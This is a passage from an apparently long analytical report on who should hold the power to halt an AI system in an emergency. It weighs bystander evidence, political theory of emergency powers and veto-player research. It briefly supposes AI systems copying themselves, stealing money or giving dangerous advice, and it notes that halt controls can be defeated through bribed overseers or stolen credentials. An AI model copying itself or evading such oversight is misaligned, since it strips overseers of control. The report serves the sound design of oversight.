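The fatal accident at Davis station in February 2026 is a less clear case of diffused responsibility than it first appears. More than a dozen people passed the trapped man in 22 minutes without pressing the stop button, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), a news report based on the surveillance footage. That is about one person every two minutes, so many of them may have had no other bystander to rely on. Perez notes that they were walking on a parallel staircase and that two of them pulled at the man briefly before moving on. Those two evidently saw that something was wrong, but perhaps it did not occur to them that they could stop the machine.

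Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, and that the call brought transit staff. The caller took responsibility but left the decision to an official. An engineer who notices an AI agent misbehaving could easily do the same, reporting it to her manager even though she has the authority to stop it herself. Assigning a particular employee to stop the escalator might not have saved the man either. Infobae reports that the inspector on duty, who had started work at 4:45, was going through the checklist for opening the station.

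In other escalator accidents, bystanders did use the stop button. The City of Cambridge's public notice *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an accident in June 2026 in which passers-by pressed it and the trapped person escaped unhurt. The local television station WHDH (2026) reported that in the second Davis accident, in July, the person just ahead of the rider pressed the button and the rider escaped with a hand injury.

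Broader evidence also suggests that bystanders usually act. Philpot and colleagues (2020), whose work Perez cites, examined security-camera footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. But a fight in the street is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the foot of an escalator. An AI system copying files may produce nothing more alarming than a line in a log, so its overseers could hesitate more than people who witness a fight.

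### Safeguards that weaken each other

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why hiring more guards for nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. Guards may each leave the watching to the others. Every new guard is also a new insider, who could help a thief or make a mistake that disables the other protections. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

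Shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of extra people. Five overseers who act independently are more reliable than a single one who catches 90% of emergencies, as long as each of them acts in more than 37% of emergencies. This calculation leaves out Sagan's other two concerns. If any of five accounts can halt an AI system, an attacker can shut it down by stealing any one of five passwords. And if a company responds to having five overseers by releasing systems it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, the number of emergencies may rise. If emergencies rose by about 80%, cutting the share missed from 10% to 5.6% would not reduce the number missed.

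### Acting when the others would not

People who each have the power to act alone can also use it too readily. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013, journal article 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants the common good and any member can take a step that affects them all. If each member follows their own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, even though everyone means well, because the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, first compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

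Suppose halting an AI system would do one unit of net harm. Five overseers independently estimate the value of a halt, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. Each overseer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that a halt would help, but the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. With ten overseers, it is 82%.

The same reasoning applies to a veto. If all five must consent to a halt, the person who most underestimates the danger decides, and the system runs for too long. Similarly, if any overseer can restart a halted system, the most optimistic one will. Bostrom and his colleagues' argument is therefore a warning about any act one person can perform alone, not just halting an AI system. A designer should give individuals the act that does less damage when they are wrong.

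Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which would discourage people from acting alone. An entry on the unilateralist's curse on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says group members can follow the principle by adopting a joint decision procedure, talking before they act, or deferring to one another's beliefs. A formal vote would take away the individual's power to halt, but a short call beforehand would preserve it and might expose an obvious misreading.

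*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, disputes the principle and stresses that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The standard examples of the curse also include irreversible acts, such as leaking information about weapons or releasing rabbits in Australia. A halted AI system can usually run again, so a mistaken halt often only causes a delay until others review it. The curse is a more serious objection to letting one person halt a system when an abrupt stop could itself hurt people.

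Deferring to colleagues is especially difficult in an emergency, because overseers may not know what the others think. Suppose that one of the five sees a danger and the other four are silent. If all four have looked and seen nothing, the odds are about 4,070 to 1 that it is a false alarm. If each is waiting for somebody else to act, or has not opened the message, their silence is no evidence, and the odds, based on what she has seen, are 2 to 1 that the danger is real. If overseers had to reply "halt" or "no danger", she would not have to guess what silence means. If there is no time for replies and she has no idea what the silence means, she should ignore it and halt, unless a false stop would do more than twice as much harm as failing to stop a real danger.

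## What have political theorists said for and against a single decider in an emergency?

Political theorists have argued for centuries about whether governments should let one person decide in an emergency, as an overseer does when she halts an AI system because she thinks there is no time to wait for her colleagues to reply. Most of these theorists were asking who should order vigorous action against invasions and conspiracies, so not all of their reasons apply to switching something off.

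### The Roman dictator

After expelling their kings, the Romans gave the highest office to two consuls, who served for a year and could each block the other's acts. They later created tribunes, officers of the common people who could stop acts of the government. When the state was in grave danger, a consul could name a dictator, who commanded alone for up to six months.

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), Machiavelli argues that a republic needs the office of dictator because its ordinary procedures are slow. No magistrate can do anything by himself, and "it takes time to add these wills together". On this account, the delay comes from the need for consent rather than the number of officials. A republic without a faster procedure must either obey its laws and perish or break them to survive. Machiavelli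 dislikes the second option too, because people who get used to breaking the law for good reasons will later break it for bad ones. He therefore wants the law to provide for emergencies in advance.

A Roman dictator could choose remedies without consulting anyone and punish without appeal, but he could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. Machiavelli says that no dictator ever did Rome anything but good, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because he counts only dictators appointed by the regular procedure. He blames the later tyranny on how long some citizens held command. If he is right, the time limit and the method of appointment protected Rome at least as much as the character of its dictators.

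He also praises an arrangement in Venice that did not rely on one person. A few citizens could decide urgent matters without further consultation, provided that they all agreed. Keeping the group small shortens the wait for unanimity. With the illustrative response times used earlier, in which each person takes 20 minutes on average, three people who must all approve take about 37 minutes and a hundred take about 104.

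Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguishes two kinds of emergency power. If the government only needs to act more vigorously, it can concentrate its power in one or two of its members. If the laws stand in the way, the state can name a supreme ruler who suspends them. That ruler "can do anything, except make laws", and his term must be very short and cannot be extended. Rousseau thinks a crisis soon either destroys the state or passes, after which a dictator has nothing useful left to do.

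Rousseau worried mainly that the Romans used the early dictatorship too freely. They named dictators for elections and religious ceremonies, and he feared that people would come to see the office as an empty title. A company that halts its AI systems for every minor fault could have a similar problem. Its engineers might respond slowly to the next halt because the last ten were unnecessary.

Rousseau argues that the later Romans made the opposite mistake. When Catiline conspired to seize power in 63 BC, the Senate gave special authority to the consuls instead of calling for a dictator. The consul Cicero had to exceed his powers to defeat the plot, and later had to answer for putting citizens to death. Rousseau suggests that Cicero wanted the credit for saving Rome, but could not nominate himself as dictator and could not be sure that his colleague would choose him. On this account, the emergency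 procedure depended on an official who had a personal reason not to start it.

### Speed, discretion and blame

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke defends *prerogative*, the ruler's power to act for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. He gives two reasons for it. A legislature is usually too large, and so too slow, for urgent business, and nobody can foresee every accident. For example, a strict reading of the law would forbid pulling down an innocent man's house to keep a fire next door from spreading.

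Demolishing the house is much like an emergency halt, since both give up something useful to keep a danger from spreading. Unlike the demolition, though, a pause can be reversed. If Locke is right to allow the demolition, the case for letting someone quickly pause a computer system is stronger, except where the pause itself could hurt people.

Locke warns that people tolerate prerogative, a ruler's discretionary power, under a good ruler, and that a bad successor then cites this as a precedent. If the ruler and the legislature disagree about whether he has abused this power, "there can be no judge on earth". An AI company can avoid this second problem more easily than a king could, because a board or court can review a shutdown afterwards.

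Montesquieu wants to divide the powers of government so that each restrains the others, but he wants a single person to hold the executive power. In Book XI of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), he argues that one person administers this power better than many because it needs speed, while many people often make better laws than one.

Alexander Hamilton developed this argument in *The Federalist 70* (1788), defending the proposed US Constitution against critics who wanted several presidents or a president bound by a council. He claims that decisiveness, activity, secrecy and speed all decline as the number of people in charge grows. One reason he gives is that people often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, and those who are consulted and disapprove feel honour-bound to defeat it. The waiting times calculated earlier leave out this opposition, because they assume that everyone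 who answers agrees.

Hamilton's other main argument is that when several people share an executive decision, the public can't tell who was responsible for a bad one. A governor can say his council overruled him, and the council can say it was too divided to do better. Hamilton cites his own state of New York, where the governor and a council appointed officials together and each blamed the other for scandalous choices. He concludes that people can watch a single executive more closely and remove him more easily.

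The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no legal code can specify in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what it will require, so someone has to decide both. For Schmitt, whoever makes that decision is the real sovereign, regardless of the constitution. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides theorists into those who want governments to meet a crisis within the law and those who think a serious crisis calls for a response outside it. Schmitt belongs to the second group and Machiavelli largely to the first.

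Schmitt is right that someone has to apply a rule, but that doesn't mean the person who decides whether there is an emergency should also decide how to respond or for how long. In February 1933 the German president suspended civil liberties by emergency decree at the request of Hitler, whose party Schmitt later joined, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, make a more practical case in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it can act faster, keep secrets and draw on better information, while the other branches have little relevant experience. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they add that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than legal checks do. Their argument is weaker for a single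 decider inside an AI company, because its chief executive does not face voters. It also concerns a branch of government with many thousands of staff, who may disagree among themselves before the president hears anything.

### The case for sharing the power

Rome had just got rid of its kings, and the consuls' mutual veto was meant to let either consul stop a colleague who abused his office without waiting for his year to end. Hamilton objects that Roman history records many harmful quarrels between the consuls and no particular benefits from having two of them. However, the benefits would be hard to find in the historical record, because historians may have had nothing to record when a consul abandoned a plan that he expected his colleague to block.

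Hamilton also notes that the Roman consuls came to avoid conflicts by dividing the government by lot, so that one stayed in Rome while the other commanded in the provinces. Each could then act in his own area without the other's agreement. AI overseers could divide authority in a similar way, with one responsible for the model and another for the servers, as long as stopping either was enough to end the danger.

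Beyond the Roman example, the case for sharing power draws on Montesquieu, who wants power to check power because people who have it tend to use as much of it as they can. James Madison argues in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that a written boundary isn't enough to make such checks work in practice. Each part of government needs both the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

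Madison's point about motive applies to shutting down an AI system. Whatever the procedure says, a sales director whose bonus depends on the system has a motive to keep it running, so someone whose reputation depends on catching dangers is better motivated to stop it. But Madison also doubted that an absolute presidential veto over laws would be safe, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might betray the public with it on extraordinary ones.

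Destutt de Tracy was less comfortable than Montesquieu with a single executive. In *A Commentary and Review of Montesquieu's "Spirit of Laws"*, he argued that a society cannot distribute power in the way most favourable to liberty if it gives too much to one man.

Hamilton disputes that power is safer in several hands, because a small council can easily conspire under a clever leader and its members have more influence together than any of them would alone. His example is the decemvirs, ten Romans who received extraordinary powers to write a code of laws and then ruled as tyrants. Montesquieu tells the same story but emphasises that the Romans had suspended every other office, leaving the ten with legislative, executive and judicial power. Both accounts suggest that a check depends on independence as well as numbers. If the five executives on a halt committee all report to the same chief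 executive, their judgments may not be independent.

A shared decision need not be slow if the people making it have prepared. In an article on the American response to terrorism, *In Case of Emergency* (2009), the legal theorist Stephen Holmes compares governments to hospital emergency staff. Doctors and nurses often have only minutes to save a patient, but they follow protocols because people under pressure make avoidable and fatal mistakes. Holmes thinks this undermines the claim that an emergency calls for freedom from rules.

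In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that ordinary people need not stop deliberating and leave an emergency to their leaders, because they can do much of the deliberating beforehand. One of her examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation, in which someone who has practised the steps can start pressing on a stranger's chest without waiting for an official. A population trained this way responds faster because it has thousands of potential deciders.

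Defenders of a single decider can reply that prepared procedures work only for emergencies that someone foresaw. The objection is fair when the right response depends on the danger. No protocol could have specified exactly how Cicero should defeat Catiline, for example. But a halt is unusually easy to rehearse, because the same switch can interrupt an AI system that is stealing money, copying itself or giving dangerous advice. Staff can practise using the switch without knowing which problem will occur, though a halt that requires a handoff is harder to rehearse.

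### What an extra consent costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock generalized the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They consider a group that chooses its voting rule before anyone knows which future decisions will go against them. Each member faces two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harms they expect to suffer when others make decisions against their wishes. *Decision costs* are the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

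When a decision needs only one person's approval, external costs are high because any single member could impose a decision on everyone else. These costs fall as more people must agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, where nobody can lose out without having consented. Decision costs start low and rise with the number of required approvals, slowly at first and then steeply. Near unanimity, each remaining person knows that the others cannot proceed without them, so they can hold out for a concession. Plotted against the number of required approvals, the sum of the two costs is U-shaped, and the best rule is at its lowest point.

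In Buchanan and Tullock's model, people may disagree because their interests differ, even if everyone understands the situation perfectly. The earlier calculation about missed stops and false stops assumed instead that everyone wanted the same thing and that some people misread the evidence.

For example, five companies might share an AI system and need a rule for halting it. A halt imposes external costs on any company that still needs the system. The numbers in this table are invented to show the shape of the curves.

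| Approvals required | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if decisions cost three times as much | Total if decisions cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 33 | 35 | **42** |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 21 | **27** | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | **15** | 29 | 78 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 47 | 152 |
| 5 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 93 | 310 |

In ordinary times, the companies do best with three approvals. In an emergency, each minute of discussion does more harm, so the decision-cost curve becomes steeper and the best number falls to two or even one. Buchanan and Tullock expect a group to choose different rules for different kinds of decision.

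The model assumes that unanimity has no external costs, which is reasonable only if leaving things as they are harms nobody. But when an AI system is already doing damage, a company that wants a halt and can't get one suffers because of the others' refusal. This external cost rises with the number of approvals required. If it were 0, 4, 16, 36 and 64 for the five rules, the ordinary totals would become 33, 25, 31, 53 and 95, and the best rule would be two approvals instead of three, even without an emergency.

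A vote on whether to start the system is different, because there unanimity does protect any company that the system might harm.

The parliament of Poland–Lithuania shows what can happen when every member must consent. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could use the *liberum veto* ("free veto") to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments and powerful nobles who wanted to block a reform needed to bribe only one deputy. Under King Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years until 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. Montesquieu wrote that Poland's laws aimed at the independence of individuals and resulted in "the oppression of the whole". Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the country.

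Poland also had elected kings whom foreign powers helped to choose, so its collapse was not the work of the veto alone. Simple arithmetic still shows how fragile such a rule is in a large assembly. If each of 150 deputies independently has a 1% chance of objecting, someone will object 78% of the time. With five members, the figure is only 5%. (Political scientists who study veto players, the actors whose agreement a government needs to change its policy, have tested the idea on modern states.)

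If each overseer of an AI system had a liberum veto, one bribed overseer could keep the system running or keep it off, depending on the default. A competitor might pay an overseer to keep it off.

Montesquieu describes a related source of delay in the assemblies of Germany, where deputies had to wait for instructions from home on each question. He says one person's caprice could stop the government on the most urgent occasions. An AI oversight panel would have the same weakness if its members represented different agencies and had to call their superiors before voting. A five-member panel could then have to wait for ten people, the members and their superiors.

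### Declaring the emergency and acting in it

A constitution can also give one person the power to act without letting that person decide whether there is an emergency. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes emergency rules by who may declare an emergency, who must approve the declaration and who then receives which powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, present the Roman dictatorship as a model of separating the power to declare from the power to act, since the dictator could not appoint himself. Someone who gains power from an emergency has a reason to claim that there is one and to deny that it is over. Schmitt's sovereign, unlike the Roman dictator, decides both whether there is an emergency and how to end it.

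Appointing a dictator put the Roman consuls under another man's command, which Machiavelli says brought them some shame. The Romans therefore let the consuls choose the dictator, on the theory that people resent a harm less when they bring it on themselves. The managers of an AI company might likewise accept an independent safety officer more readily if they had chosen that officer, though they might choose someone unlikely to challenge them.

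A company loses money while its AI system is off, so it is usually tempted to declare too few emergencies rather than too many, and may do so. It therefore makes sense for people who don't profit from the system to decide whether it must stop, and for its engineers to carry out the order.

This arrangement is fast only if the engineers must obey the order to halt. If they must obey and need five minutes to carry it out, the total is 25 minutes. If they may refuse and need 20 minutes to judge the matter for themselves, a halt needs two consents in sequence and takes 40 minutes on average before anyone touches a switch. Each side would then have a veto over halting, so a separation of powers can turn into a consensus rule without anyone intending it.

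Another compromise is to limit how long emergency powers last. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed temporary powers for the period after a major terrorist attack. According to an *Editor's Note* (2004) in the *Yale Law Journal*, the president would ask Congress to authorise a state of emergency, which would lapse unless Congress renewed it at fixed intervals by growing supermajorities.

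Ackerman gave some possible figures in an article for The American Prospect, although he said he had no stake in the details. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority in both houses could then extend the powers for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. One person could therefore start an emergency quickly, but fewer votes would be needed to end it as it went on. In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, 50 could block the first extension, 41 the second, 31 the third and 21 any after that.

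Legal scholars have disagreed about whether this was wise. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, attack the popular idea of setting the Constitution aside in emergencies. In practice, emergencies also seldom have a clear beginning or end, so a rule that depends on dates can force legislators either to let useful powers lapse or to keep declaring an emergency after its conditions have become normal.

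An AI company would need to be careful about what it applied Ackerman's escalator to. He wants emergency powers to become harder to keep because they threaten liberty. If the company applied his percentages to a halt, a little over a fifth of its board could eventually switch a dangerous system back on by voting against renewing the halt. The company could instead apply them to running the system after a serious warning, so that each renewal required more agreement. Temporary halts that lapse without confirmation use only the first step of his scheme, in which one person acts and a larger group soon reviews the decision.

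### When the emergency act is a stop

Hamilton thinks that dividing authority equally among several magistrates would ruin an executive, and so would requiring the executive to obtain a council's agreement. In both arrangements, people can obstruct one another. This is a strong argument against giving several people a veto over halting an AI system, but it has little force against giving each of them the power to halt it alone, because nobody else would have to agree.

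Hamilton's claim that larger numbers are slower holds only if everyone must approve. In that case, with the response times used earlier, the average wait rises from 20 minutes for one person to 59 for ten. If any one of the ten can order the halt, and all of them would, the average falls to 2 minutes. Hamilton also lists secrecy as an advantage of a single decider, but anyone who can halt a system without consulting others has the same advantage, however many colleagues share that power.

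Rome had tribunes as well as dictators. Montesquieu distinguishes the *power of resolving*, which is the power to order something or change what others have ordered, from the *power of rejecting*, which is the power only to annul another's decision and is the one the tribunes had. Rousseau says that a tribune could do nothing himself but could prevent anything from being done, and that this made the office more revered than the ruler's. One person's power to halt an AI system without anyone else's approval closely resembles a tribune's power, since that person can interrupt the system but can't use it for their own ends.

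Montesquieu thought that the tribunes' power went too far. It was useful against new laws, but it also let them stop the executive, which he says caused "infinite mischief". He argued that executive action needs little restraint because it has natural limits and usually consists of brief operations. That reasoning doesn't cover an AI system, which may run day and night, make thousands of decisions an hour and have no natural stopping point. His objection still applies when the system is itself handling an emergency, such as keeping hospital power supplies stable during a storm, because a lone overseer who stops it is obstructing the emergency response.

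Rousseau argues that a tribunate grows weaker as its membership increases. When the Roman tribunes wanted to grow from five to ten, the Senate agreed because it expected to use one against another. Ten AI overseers would be weak in the same way if any one of them could restart a system that another had halted.

Hamilton's argument about blame holds up better than his argument about speed. If any of five people can halt a system and none of them does, each can say that the others were watching. Someone who halts it by mistake is easier to blame, because that person acted alone. This difference could make people even more reluctant to act than the volunteer's dilemma suggests. Electronic logs help because they can record who received an alarm and when, but they can't show why someone didn't respond.

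A company can keep the clear responsibility Hamilton valued by naming one duty officer who must answer for every missed stop, while also letting four colleagues halt the system. Suppose the officer misses one real emergency in ten, and each colleague independently steps in 44% of the time, as in the earlier volunteer's dilemma with five people. The group then misses about 1% of emergencies. The colleagues would probably rely on the officer and step in less often. Even if each stepped in only 10% of the time, the group would miss 6.6%, compared with 10% for the officer alone.

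Hamilton also assumes that his executive wants to act. He fears that rivals will hold back an energetic president, and says less about a president who would rather do nothing. The head of an AI company may well be reluctant to stop a profitable system, and giving that person sole control of the shutdown leaves no one who could overcome that reluctance. The choice of a single decider may therefore matter more than having only one.

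Hamilton's own reasoning supports having a larger group decide whether to restart the system. He accepts that disagreement is useful in a legislature, where deciding quickly is more often harmful than helpful and opposition can restrain the majority's excesses. Once the system is off and nobody depends on it from minute to minute, the people deciding whether to restart it are in much the same position as legislators, because they have time to argue.

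## Do governments with more veto players respond more slowly to crises?

Hamilton expected an executive to act slowly if it needs several people's consent, and political scientists have since compared how governments with few and many veto players behave in a crisis. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) counts the US president, the House and the Senate as veto players because the constitution makes them so, and the parties in a European coalition because the government needs their votes. He predicts that large policy changes become harder as veto players grow more numerous, disagree more with each other and become more united internally.

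### Which changes can pass

Suppose several parties must agree on how strictly to limit public life during an epidemic, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (everyone stays at home). The current policy is 20, and each party prefers whichever policy is closer to its favourite.

| Party | Favourite policy | Policies it prefers to the current one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | between 20 and 60 |
| B | 60 | between 20 and 100 |
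| C | 80 | above 20 |
| D | 25 | between 20 and 30 |
| E | 10 | between 0 and 20 |

If A and C are the only veto players, they can agree on anything between 20 and 60. Giving B a veto makes no difference, because B's favourite lies between theirs, so B likes every change they both like. In an earlier article, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Giving D a veto cuts the range to between 20 and 30, and with E no change is possible.

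A crisis can also change what the parties want. If the hospitals fill up and every party's favourite policy rises by 30 points, all five would accept anything between 20 and 60, the same range that A and C had on their own before.

When a decision has several parts, a veto player's internal unity affects how many changes can pass. Tsebelis imagines a parliament of five equal parties, in which any three can pass a law. Many changes are possible because different groups of three can support different proposals. If three of the parties form a stable government, each of them can block a law, so fewer changes can pass. A divided party resembles the parliament without a stable government, since outsiders can look for a proposal that some majority of its members will accept.

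Until 1987, any member government of the European Union could in practice block a law. A new treaty then let a large majority of governments pass many laws without the others' consent. Hundreds of laws followed, and Tsebelis notes that the single market was complete within five years. The governments that gave up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market, so the new voting rule can't be the only cause.

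A government that can easily change its policy can also easily change it back. In 2001 the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins described a trade-off between *decisiveness*, the ability to change policy, and *resoluteness*, the ability to stick to it. Tsebelis doesn't prefer either, because the value of stability depends on what it preserves. He argues that having many veto players keeps deficits at the level a country is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Similarly, if the same people had to agree to both stopping and restarting an AI system, veto players who made it hard to stop would also make it hard to restart.

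### Waiting for the other side to give in

Veto players may delay a change even when all of them want it. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, ask why countries put up with large deficits and inflation for years before ending them. In their model, solving the problem requires higher taxes, and each of two groups hopes the other will pay most of them. They call the result a "war of attrition", which ends when one group gives in and accepts the larger share.

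Neither group knows how much the delay is hurting the other. In simplified form, if the total bill is *B* and the group that gives in pays a share *α* of it, the other group pays 1 − *α*, so winning saves (2*α* − 1)*B*. If the other side has a probability *p* of giving in during the next month, it is worth holding out for that month as long as the harm from waiting, *c*, satisfies

*c* < *p*(2*α* − 1)*B*.

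For example, suppose the bill is 100, the loser pays 70% of it, and the other side has a 10% chance of giving in over the next month. Winning would save a group 40, so each group will hold out for another month if that costs it less than 4. As time passes, it becomes clearer which group is suffering more. A worsening crisis can speed this up by raising *c*, while outside help that eases conditions for both groups can prolong the delay.

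If the groups had to split the bill equally, *α* would be one half and neither would gain anything by waiting. This suggests a remedy for two companies that each have a veto over halting a shared AI system and disagree about who should compensate its customers. If they agreed in advance to split the cost equally, they would have less reason to hold out, even if both kept their vetoes. The agreement would not help if one company thought the system was safe.

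Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the model's predictions on data from rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a deficit above 4.75% of national income as a crisis, and about a quarter of their observations met that definition. In the year after a crisis, presidential systems cut the deficit by an average of 3.4 percentage points of national income, compared with 1.5 points for governments without a directly elected president. After four years the gap had narrowed, with cuts of 5.3 points in presidential systems and 4.0 points in the others.

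However, a presidential system can have many veto players. Tsebelis counts many in the presidential United States and only one in parliamentary Britain. Alesina and colleagues also used a seven-point index of the constraints on a country's leader, which tests his theory more closely. Their estimates imply that in a crisis, a government with the fewest constraints would cut its deficit by 2.4 points more in the first year than one with the most. The gap grows to 3.2 points over four years, so the more constrained governments did not catch up within that time.

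The comparison controls for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year. The results held when Alesina and colleagues also controlled for income per person, trade and private credit. But a country that loosens the constraints on its leader may be changing in other ways, for instance after a coup. The same index had no clear effect on how fast governments brought down high inflation, although presidential systems again did better. Alesina and colleagues add that a government strong enough to act quickly may impose most of the cost on its opponents.

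### Four governments in the crisis of 1997

Deficits usually build up over years, whereas the financial crisis that began in Thailand in July 1997 reached its neighbours within weeks. *Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre 2001) compares how four governments dealt with it. MacIntyre argues that investors fear both a government that can't act and one that might do anything, so their risk should be lowest with a moderate number of veto players and higher with very few or very many.

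| Country | Veto players | How the government responded | What happened to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | quickly at first, then more and more erratically | output fell 13% in 1998 |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling party's leadership) | with repeated reversals | output fell 6.2% in 1998 |
| Philippines | 3 | sometimes late, but fairly consistently | mildest loss of investment |
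| Thailand | at least 6 | with reforms that its own members blocked | severe loss of investment |

In March 1997 the Thai government ordered ten of the country's weakest finance companies to raise more capital within sixty days. Several senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies and prevented the order's enforcement. In June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies, but the second-largest party in the coalition blocked their closure. By late July the central bank had lent the sixteen companies the equivalent of about a tenth of national income. The prime minister could not overrule his partners without risking the collapse of his government. He resigned in November.

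Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had no such partners. His government banned some bets against share prices but soon lifted the ban. In December it cut the budget by 18% and then raised interest rates, but by the summer of 1998 it was loosening both policies. At the end of August Mahathir ended free exchange of the currency, then dismissed his finance minister, who had led the austerity programme. MacIntyre quotes a businessman complaining that nobody could quantify the risk from these "flip-flops". An AI system could face similar reversals if one person could halt and restart it alone.

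In the Philippines, the same government responded to the crisis faster when it didn't need anyone else's consent. President Fidel Ramos could cut most departmental spending by 25% on his own authority, and the central bank could tighten the rules for banks using powers that the legislature had already given it. A tax reform needed the consent of both houses of Congress, and it missed several deadlines before passing in December 1997. The Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry in November 1997, and Congress took until early 1998 to agree on a replacement. The tax reform was also more controversial than the banking rules, so the number of consents required may not explain the whole difference.

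MacIntyre accepts that four cases can't prove much. His count of veto players also depends on a judgement about Thailand. The parties there had few ideological differences, so Tsebelis's rule about absorbed players might have removed most of them from the count. MacIntyre counts them all because each had a reason to object to any proposal, to win money and projects for its supporters. Buchanan and Tullock expected this kind of holding out for concessions when a decision needs nearly unanimous agreement.

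### Lockdowns in 2020

Almost every government faced the same problem within a few weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted restrictions in spring 2020. Other things being equal, stronger democracies were slower to close schools and workplaces. But governments largely did what other governments had done, and stronger democracies were more influenced by those decisions. In a companion article, *Follow my leader*, the same researchers conclude that neighbours' decisions seem to have affected the timing more than each country's own assessment of the epidemic.

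Redlin's *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (2022) tracked 173 countries daily from January 2020 to October 2021. Infections and vaccination explained only a limited part of the differences in how strict governments were, so she also examined region, wealth and political institutions. Democracies and countries with stronger institutions introduced lockdowns more slowly and made them milder. Richer countries also chose milder restrictions but responded faster, so a comparison of democracies with other countries has to account for wealth.

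Neither result directly tests Tsebelis's theory, because a democracy can have one veto player or many. *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* comes closer, since it classifies governments by how many parties held real power in 2020. Countries with a majority government and fewer than about 4.5 effective parties (a count that gives larger parties more weight) were more inclined to impose a lockdown. The method looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome, so it does not estimate the effect of one feature with the others held constant. The study also examines whether governments imposed a lockdown, not how long they took to do so.

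Having one veto player does not guarantee a fast response. Italy's coalition government announced a national lockdown on 9 March 2020, two weeks before Britain's single-party government did. British ministers had no coalition partner to persuade, but they still had to decide that a lockdown was necessary. Italy's decision shows that several parties can agree on a drastic measure when the danger is obvious. It doesn't show that coalitions are faster, because the epidemic reached Italy first.

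Copying between governments also makes the effect of veto players harder to measure. If a dozen governments close their schools in the same week because their neighbours did, the closure dates are unlikely to reflect differences in their constitutions. AI companies may behave similarly, each finding it easier to halt a model after a competitor has done so. But a company may have no one to copy in an emergency that involves a single system and lasts an hour.

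### From weeks to minutes

All of this evidence concerns decisions that took days, months or years. Alesina and colleagues measured deficits once a year, so they could not have detected a delay of a week, let alone ten minutes. Some of a legislature's delay also comes from drafting, committee hearings and a second chamber, none of which an emergency halt needs.

The Thai case is a guide mainly to halts that need the consent of someone who profits from the AI system. Thailand's six or more coalition parties could not settle the fate of the finance companies between March and November. They had plenty of time to reply to one another, but some of them stood to lose from the reform. By contrast, with the illustrative response times used earlier, six people who must all approve a halt, and are all willing to, would take 49 minutes on average.

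Constitutions can also be misleading about who has to agree in an emergency. Many countries have laws that let ministers or health officials act first and answer to parliament later, much as Ackerman proposed. Karl Wennberg, one of Sebhatu's co-authors, said in a Linköping University statement (2020) that by May 2020 more than 100 countries had introduced pandemic legislation that weakened democratic processes. Where a law let a minister close schools by decree, the coalition parties that a researcher counts as veto players may have had no formal vote on the closure.

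Countries with many veto players have the most to gain from emergency laws that bypass them, and some may have passed such laws for that reason. A weak link between the number of veto players and the timing of lockdowns would therefore not show that vetoes cause no delay in an emergency. To separate the effect of vetoes from the effect of emergency laws, a researcher would need to record whose consent each restriction legally required on the day the government imposed it.

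## What do reactors, oil platforms and blockchains show about stopping rules?

Engineers who design an emergency shutdown must specify exactly how many signals it needs, because a machine can't rely on an unwritten understanding as a cabinet can. This makes their approval rules easier to study than those of governments. Some of their shutdowns also take only seconds. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers, uses the shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants to explain what a kill switch for AI might be.

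### Sensors that vote

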